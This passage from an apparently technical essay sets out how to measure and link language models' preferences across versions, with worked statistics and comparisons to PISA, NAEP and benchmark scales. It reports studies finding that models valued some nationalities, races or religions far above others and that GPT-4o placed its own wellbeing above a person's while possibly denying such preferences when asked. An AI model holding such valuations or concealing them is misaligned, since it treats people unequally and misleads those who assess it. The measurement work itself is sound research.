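Even at small quantities, the exchange rate depends on the direction of the question. One unit of Y is worth 2 units of X, but one unit of X is worth 0.25 units of Y, which implies that one unit of Y is worth 4 units of X. Mazeika and colleagues combine both directions so that their rates are reciprocal. The geometric mean of 2 and 4 is about 2.8, which doesn't hold exactly in either direction.

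Dividing by a small slope causes the largest errors. With a gap of 0.7 between single units, a slope of 1 gives a rate of 2, a slope of 0.2 gives 33, and a slope of 0.1 gives about 1,100. A model with only a mild preference between two groups can therefore appear to value one group's lives a thousand times more than the other's, because it barely responds to the number of people saved. Two versions with slopes of 0.1 and 0.2 would have very different rates, although their fitted curves would look almost equally flat. It is safer to report the slope and the gap along with the rate, and to compare rates on a logarithmic scale.

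### Published exchange rates

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues published widely noticed exchange rates for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The model treated about ten lives in the United States as worth one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives as worth one atheist life. It also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked outright, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

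In late 2025, Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* applied a similar method to newer models, using groups defined by race, sex, immigration status and religion. GPT-5 valued lives in most racial groups almost equally, but valued white lives at a twentieth of the others. Of the models tested, only Grok 4 Fast valued lives roughly equally across race and sex.

Some of these figures allow a direct comparison between two models from one developer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, one South Asian life was worth 18 white lives and one Black life was worth 8. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures work out to about 17 and 12.5. The first rate is nearly the same for both models, but the second differs, and decisiveness can't explain that difference, although sampling error might. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5 as directly would require rates for the same groups, collected with the same prompts.

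Arctotherium's largest exchange rate is from Claude Haiku 4.5, which valued the life of an undocumented immigrant at roughly 7,000 times that of an officer of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. At that rate, the utility gap between one life of each kind is 8.9 times the slope. A very strong preference could produce this rate, but so could a moderate one with a small slope, meaning that utility rises little as the number of lives grows. If no question offered as many as 7,000 lives, the rate is also an extrapolation.

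A rate close to 1 also needs checking. Counting each refusal as half a vote for each option moves the groups' utilities closer together, while comparisons of different numbers within one group still give a clear slope, so the rates approach 1. A new version could then look fairer than the old one because it refuses more often.

### Exchange rates across contexts

The median 2.47-fold change that Trhlik and colleagues found is in a different kind of rate. They set the utility of "no change" to 0 and divided one outcome's utility by another's in each of the five contexts, ignoring the signs. For each pair of outcomes, they then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. The result for the median pair was 2.47 when averaged over five models, and ranged from 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

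Dividing two utilities cancels the unit, but the ratio still depends on the zero point, which here is "no change". If two outcomes have utilities of 1 and 0.5, the ratio is 2. If the model's preference for "no change" then weakens, so that both utilities rise by 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.5, although the distance between the two outcomes is the same. Ignoring the signs also hides the change when an outcome goes from good to equally bad. And if an outcome's utility is close to zero in one context, the ratio can become enormous, which may explain why the change exceeded a factor of 155 for the top 5% of pairs in one model.

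Even within a single context, this definition gives a different rate from the logarithmic curve. Suppose saving one person from group X has a utility of 1, saving one from group Y has a utility of 1.7, and both curves have a slope of 1. Dividing the utilities gives a rate of 1.7, while the curves give 2.0. Under division, two lives are worth exactly twice as much as one, but on the curves each further life adds less. So rates from the two studies are not comparable.

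The median of 2.47 also overstates how much a rate typically differs between two contexts, because it compares the highest of five values with the lowest. Two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55, and some of that is sampling error, since two runs in the same context would also differ a little. The rate between money and human life changed by a median factor of 1.89 across the five contexts. Still, context matters enough that a rate that changes by half between versions in one context is weak evidence of a general change in values. A similar change in several contexts would be much better evidence.

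### Trades that the model was never offered

Critics of the GPT-4o results objected that the researchers never asked the model to trade ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model compared pieces of news, and the researchers calculated the trade from curves fitted to its answers. News can also imply more than the outcome it describes. If someone in Switzerland has survived cholera, then someone there caught it, which is worrying in itself. A model could prefer the same news from a country where cholera is common without valuing Swiss lives less. When one critic reran the experiment with a prompt that made clear that only one of the two options would happen, the differences between countries and religions became much smaller.

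The researchers replied that a choice between saving people from one country and saving people from another already implies a trade. They added that terminal illness, which their prompts mentioned, occurs everywhere, so news of a recovery implies nothing beyond the recovery itself. This addresses the cholera example, but it doesn't explain why a clearer prompt reduced the differences. They also reported that letting models reason before answering brought the rates much closer to 1.

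The accuracy of the fitted utilities on held-out pairs gives some support to inferring trades that nobody offered, since the fit has not seen those pairs either. But an exchange rate is an estimate of exactly where two options tie, and most held-out pairs are not close to a tie.

The objection is weaker for a comparison of two versions if both interpret the prompt in the same way. If the old version treats the options as news and the new one treats them as a decision, their rates can differ even when their values are the same. This can also happen if only the new version reasons before it answers.

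Instead of inferring a rate of exchange from fitted curves, an analyst can offer the trade directly. If the curves imply a rate of ten to one, the analyst can ask each version to choose between one life and five, ten or twenty, making clear that it can have only one option, and find the number at which its choices split evenly. Mazeika and colleagues measured how models value delayed money this way. They offered $1,000 now or $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months, then fitted a curve to find the sum at which each model was indifferent. As before, the point of indifference doesn't depend on decisiveness. The disadvantage is that direct questions have to cover each pair of goods separately. Twenty goods require only twenty fitted curves, but they make 190 pairs, and each pair needs its own series of offers.

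## How large the linking error is and how it grows over many versions

Ranks and exchange rates can't show how far a single outcome's value has moved. An analyst who needs that number has to link the two scales and estimate the error in the link. Part of this error is sampling error in the fitted utilities, because each version gave a limited number of answers. The rest comes from the choice of anchors, since another equally reasonable set would have given a slightly different slope and intercept. Collecting more answers reduces only the sampling error.

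### How an error in the link reaches every outcome

We can write the mean/sigma link from the new scale to the old as

linked utility = M_old + k(u − M_new)

where u is an outcome's fitted utility in the new version, k is the slope, and M_old and M_new are the anchors' average utilities in the two versions. An error in either average moves every linked utility by the same amount. An error in the slope moves an outcome further the further it is from the anchors' average. If the errors are independent, the standard error (SE, the typical size of an error) of a linked utility is given by

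SE² = SE(M)² + (u − M_new)² × SE(k)² + k² × SE(u)²

where SE(M) combines the errors of the two averages.

Suppose A to D are the anchors in the example, and every fitted utility in both versions has a standard error of 0.1. The slope is then 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05, and SE(M) is 0.056. E is half a unit from the anchors' average on the new scale, and its linked utility has a standard error of 0.08. The extra outcome F, at 6 on the new scale, is much farther from that average. Its linked utility has a standard error of 0.33, nearly all of it due to the error in the slope.

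Each shift is the new utility minus the old one, which has its own error, so the standard error rises to 0.13 for E and 0.35 for F. E's fall of 1 is about eight times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be sampling error. F would have to move by about 0.7 for us to distinguish its shift from zero.

The choice of anchors affects the slope even without sampling error. The numbers in the example are exact, but using all five original outcomes as anchors gives a slope of 0.69 instead of the correct 0.50. Leaving out A, B, C, D and E in turn gives 0.79, 0.68, 0.71, 0.89 and 0.50. A range this wide is a sign that the anchors are inconsistent with one another.

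In practice, each anchor may have shifted a little between versions. Suppose 25 anchors have shifted by independent random amounts, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the old version's units. Their average is typically off by 0.2/√25, or 0.04, and collecting more answers doesn't reduce this error.

This error doesn't average out across outcomes either. If an analyst averages the shifts of 100 outcomes about an AI's survival, independent sampling errors of 0.1 shrink to 0.01, but the linking error of 0.04 remains because all 100 outcomes use the same link. The difference between two outcomes' shifts is more reliable because an error in M cancels, leaving only the slope error, which is small if the outcomes have similar utilities.

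### A bootstrap over choices and anchors

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeating an analysis on random redraws of the data. For a linked comparison, it can redraw both the answers and the anchors:

1. For each pair of outcomes, redraw each version's answers at random from the recorded ones, with replacement, keeping the same number for each order of the options. Then refit both versions.
2. Redraw the anchors from the anchor list, also with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
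3. Compute the link from these anchors, then every outcome's shift.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of an outcome's shifts is its interval.

Running the bootstrap without the second step gives the sampling error alone. If the intervals from the full bootstrap are much wider, the analyst needs more or better anchors rather than more answers.

Bootstrap intervals can be too narrow for outcomes at the ends of the scale. If a version chose one outcome twenty times out of twenty, every redraw repeats that result. Simulating answers from the fitted model instead allows the outcome to lose occasionally.

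Anchors on the same subject may also have shifted together. Resampling whole subjects instead of single anchors accounts for this if there are enough subjects, but resampling cannot detect a shift that every anchor shares.

### The link error in PISA

International testing programmes add a term for linking error when they report trends. PISA, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science every few years. The standard error of a country's change between two cycles is

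SE(change) = √(SE_old² + SE_new² + link error²)

where the first two terms are the sampling errors of the country's averages. To estimate the link error, statisticians compare country averages from a cycle's original scaling with averages that they recompute after a later rescaling. Each country that took part in both cycles supplies one observation, and the link error is a robust estimate of the standard deviation of the differences.

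According to the OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019), the link error for reading between 2000 and 2018 is 4.04 points. If a country's average has a standard error of 2.5 points in each year, including the link error raises the smallest change that is statistically significant at the 5% level from 6.9 points to 10.5. Even if every 15-year-old in the country were tested in both years, a change of less than 7.9 points would not be significant.

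An error of this size matters for small trends but not for large ones. For example, the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that average mathematics scores across the OECD fell by 22 points between 2015 and 2025. That is more than five times the link error for reading, although the error for this mathematics comparison will differ.

PISA adds the same link error whatever a country's score. This is less suitable for utilities, because an error in the slope affects outcomes at the ends of the scale most. Each outcome therefore needs its own standard error.

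### How many anchors a slope needs

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of AI forecasting, shows how uncertain a slope can be when few points determine it. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR replaced its set of test tasks, Time Horizon 1.0, with a revised set, 1.1, and the audit examined whether forecasters can treat results from the two sets as one series.

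Seven AI systems had results on both the old and the new tasks. Costa took the logarithm of each time horizon and regressed the new results on the old. A slope of 1 would mean that the revision multiplied every horizon by the same factor. The estimated slope was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so doubling the horizon on the old tasks corresponds to multiplying it by about 2.3 on the new ones. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. A forecaster who joined the two series without adjusting for this difference in scale could mistake part of it for faster progress.

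The interval only just excludes 1, and seven systems are too few to show much more. Costa calculates that a comparison of seven systems has an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if the slope is off by about 25%. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 systems in this comparison and 23 in a second one, between the knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Both figures assume that the extra systems would be as noisy and as spread out as the existing ones.

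The MMLU comparison also shows that the slope depends on how the analyst expresses the scores. For the same six systems, the slope is 0.98 with log-odds, 1.31 with raw percentages, and 1.98 with logarithms. Only the log-odds slope, which is close to 1, suggests a simple shift between the tests.

These comparisons use AI systems as anchors, just as a comparison of values uses outcomes. In both cases, a few points measured on both scales determine the slope, and the estimate becomes more precise with more points or a wider spread. If the scatter around the line stays the same, doubling the anchors' spread improves precision as much as using four times as many anchors.

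The figure of 23 to 31 doesn't carry over to linking utilities, because it depends on the scatter and spread in Costa's data. The analyst here also needs an accurate slope, whatever its value. A slope of 1 would mean only that the two versions' utilities have equal units, and there is no reason to expect that. Anchor outcomes are easier to find than frontier AI systems, since a list of 500 outcomes could supply a hundred anchors. But an anchor outcome's value may change between versions, whereas a system that METR tests on two sets of tasks stays the same.

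### Chains of versions and fixed reference versions

A developer who releases many versions can link each one to the version before it, or link them all to one fixed reference. In a chain, the slope from version 3 to version 1 is the slope from 3 to 2 multiplied by the slope from 2 to 1. If each slope has an independent error of 5%, the combined error after nine links is about 15%. Errors accumulate faster when they are all in the same direction. If every slope is 2% too large, the product of nine slopes is about 20% too large.

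With mean/sigma and the same anchors throughout, though, the chain makes no difference. The slope from version 3 to version 1 is

(SD₁/SD₂) × (SD₂/SD₃) = SD₁/SD₃

where SD₁ is the anchors' standard deviation in version 1, and so on. The middle version cancels, as it does in the intercept, so the chain gives exactly the direct link. The two separate when the anchors change from link to link, or when the analyst collects new answers from version 2 for the second link. The main reason to use a chain is therefore to be able to replace anchors.

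Exam boards usually have new test takers at every sitting, so their linking errors build up. Wiberg, in *Equating Test Scores with Different Linkage Plans Using IRT Observed-Score Equating*, compared a direct link between the first and last of four sittings of a Swedish university admissions test with chains through one or both of the sittings in between. The scores had similar distributions at all four sittings, and the links gave similar results. Wiberg then simulated 39 conditions, 500 times each. The direct link always had the smallest errors, and the longest chain had the largest. The conditions varied the ability of the groups and the difficulty of the tests, but not whether the anchor questions stayed stable over time. A direct link is most at risk when they don't.

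Anchor outcomes can become less reliable over time. News about an election in 2028 has a different meaning for a version trained after the election. Inflation hardly changes the value of a sum of money between two releases, but the change adds up over many. Published lists of outcomes can end up in training data, so a later version may have been trained on researchers' conclusions about an earlier version's answers.

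If 3% of the original anchors change in value with each release, about 31% have changed after twelve releases, which is past the 29% at which the median slope becomes unreliable. In a chain, only 3% of the anchors change at each link, and the analyst can replace them before the next. A chain is also the only way to add new outcomes after the developer has withdrawn the reference version, since nobody can ask that version about them.

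Neither plan is best in every case. Wiberg cites a standard textbook by Kolen and Brennan, which advises using as few links as possible back to the first test but not linking back to the same test too often. Wiberg also describes a 2014 study by Liu, Guo and Dorans, which found that scales drifted most when every new test was linked to a single old one, and that linking to two or three old tests was more stable. For language models, an analyst could link each new version both to the reference and to the version before it. If the two routes give results that differ by more than their standard errors, some of the anchors have probably moved.

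### A scale that two models hold in place

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows how a scale behaves when researchers keep adding data to it. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into this measure of general capability, linking them through models tested on more than one. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and, like item response theory, places models and benchmarks on one scale.

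Like a utility scale, the index has an arbitrary zero and unit. Epoch AI fixes both by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. These models are better anchors than outcomes because a released model's ability should stay the same if its weights don't change. Other models' scores still change between editions because each edition refits all the data together. The table compares the edition in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which has data to December 2025, with a later Epoch AI edition that includes models up to June 2026.

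| Model | Earlier edition | Later edition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 150.00 |
| o4-mini | 144.92 | 146.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | 153.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152.88 | 150.71 |

Gemini 3 Flash is 0.85 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the earlier edition and 3.04 points behind it in the later one. Some of this change may come from new results for the two models, but Epoch AI warns that scores can shift slightly even for models with no new data. Subtracting a score in one edition from a score in another would therefore mix real differences between models with changes in the fit. Similarly, in a joint fit of several versions' utilities, adding version 3 can alter the estimated shift between versions 1 and 2.

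In the earlier edition of the index, the two fixed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no confidence intervals because their scores are set by definition. GPT-5.1, at 150.25, has an interval about 3 points wide, while LLaMA-7B, at 91.44, has one of 35 points. Distance from the fixed models isn't the only reason for wider intervals, since a version of GPT-4o at 129.81, almost level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has an interval of 12 points. The later edition does give GPT-5 an interval, from 147.33 to 156.34, probably because Epoch AI changed what it holds fixed when it computes the intervals. If an analyst holds an outcome's utility fixed, that utility will likewise appear to have no error, even though its value is an assumption.

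An anchor also needs an exact description. In a forum discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch gave the score of 150 to GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, but the December table lists that score for GPT-5 at high effort. For a comparison of utilities, the description should include the version's name, reasoning setting and temperature.

### Why the questions must stay the same

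Linking corrects for differences in zero and unit, but not for changes in how the questions work. The best-known example is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks what American students know. Its reading results for 9- and 17-year-olds appeared to fall between 1984 and 1986 by more than seemed plausible in two years. Many of the questions were the same, but the 1986 booklets put them in a different order, with different time limits and alongside other subjects.

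In 1988 NAEP gave the 1984 booklets to one random group of students and the 1986 booklets to another. The students with the 1986 booklets did worse, which accounted for much of the apparent fall in scores between 1984 and 1986. The original link had assumed that the shared questions were equally hard in both years because their wording was the same. Albert Beaton, who analysed the results with Rebecca Zwick, advised researchers to keep the measure the same when they want to measure change.

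An analyst who has to change a prompt can repeat NAEP's experiment by giving the old and new prompts to the same model version. But testing one version isn't enough if the new prompt affects versions differently.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, found that this can be a very large effect. Hung asked eight language models about 15 outcomes relevant to the welfare of AI systems, such as shutdown, free time and human oversight. Each model answered through five instruments, meaning five ways of asking, with five repetitions:

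- a forced choice between two outcomes, with the wording of Mazeika and colleagues
- a task in which the model collects points until the cost attached to them becomes too high, with the cost given in numbers
- the same kind of task with the cost described in words
- a direct question about the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another
- a prediction of what the model itself would choose

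Hung then divided the variance in the scores among its sources. Differences between models that persisted across instruments accounted for 2.7% of the total. Differences between models that changed with the instrument accounted for 18.6%, which is 87.6% of the two combined. Most of what distinguished one model's ordering of the outcomes from another's therefore depended on how Hung asked. In 200 simulated studies where the instrument made no difference, the instrument-dependent share averaged 27.8% and was below 36.5% in 95% of the studies. Removing any one instrument or model, or four outcomes that suited one of the instruments poorly, left the observed share between 77.7% and 93.4%.

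The forced choices and the self-predictions ranked the outcomes almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. The forced choices had a correlation of only 0.01 with the numerical cost task and −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung can't rule out that the negative correlation came from an error in the direction of the verbal scale. Still, no slope and intercept can align two sets of scores that are almost uncorrelated, so an analyst who used forced choices for the old version and the cost task for the new one could not link the two versions.

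These correlations cover all eight models, but the 87.6% comes from only five. Dividing the variance required a score for every combination of model, instrument, outcome and repetition, so Hung excluded Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3, which had missing scores. Claude gave a usable answer to only 63.3% of the questions and answered zero to every trade-off question that Hung could score. The 87.6% therefore excludes the models that most often declined or failed to answer.

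Hung also standardised the scores for each model and instrument separately, because the instruments use different units. This removed any difference between models in overall level or spread, so the study can't show whether one model cares more strongly about everything than another. Like standardising utilities, it may also have spread a change in one outcome across the other 14. The figures for individual outcomes are therefore less certain than the overall share. Of the 15 outcomes, only human oversight reached the reliability Hung considers necessary for judging an individual case.

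The instruments may also disagree because they measure different things. A model's stated preferences may not match how many points it will give up, and the forced-choice result could still be a reliable measure of forced choices. But a claim that a new version values its own survival less needs support from more than one instrument if it doesn't specify which was used. Repeating the same questions adds little. Hung estimates that going from five repetitions to ten would raise the reliability of a model's profile from 0.35 to 0.38, while going from five instruments to ten would raise it to 0.52.

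Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3 have the same base model and differ only in their later training, yet their scores had a correlation of just 0.05. Noise may explain much of this, since only 37.1% of the answers from Hermes were usable. Even so, an analyst choosing anchors shouldn't assume that outcomes kept their value just because two versions have the same base model.

### Reporting a linked comparison

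No standard exists for reporting linked utilities. The following procedure covers the main errors:

1. Put the same outcomes to both versions with the same prompt, temperature and reasoning setting. Publish the raw answers and the share that were unusable.
2. Choose the main anchors before seeing the new version's utilities, and give a reason for each group of them. Name at least two other defensible sets, such as one that leaves out a whole subject and one that consists of sums of money.
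3. Report the slope and the intercept with their standard errors, and the range of slopes from leaving out one anchor at a time.
4. Give each outcome's shift in the old version's units, with an interval from a bootstrap over both answers and anchors.
5. Show the shifts under every anchor set side by side, including sets that remove the main result.
6. Repeat the most important comparison with a different instrument.
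7. In a series of versions, state which version is the reference and which edition of the fit the numbers come from.

For the running example, with the standard errors assumed earlier, a report could read: "If A to D kept their values, E fell by 1.0 (sampling interval 0.75 to 1.25). If A and E kept their values, B, C and D rose by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. We prefer the first account because the new version's training targeted E."
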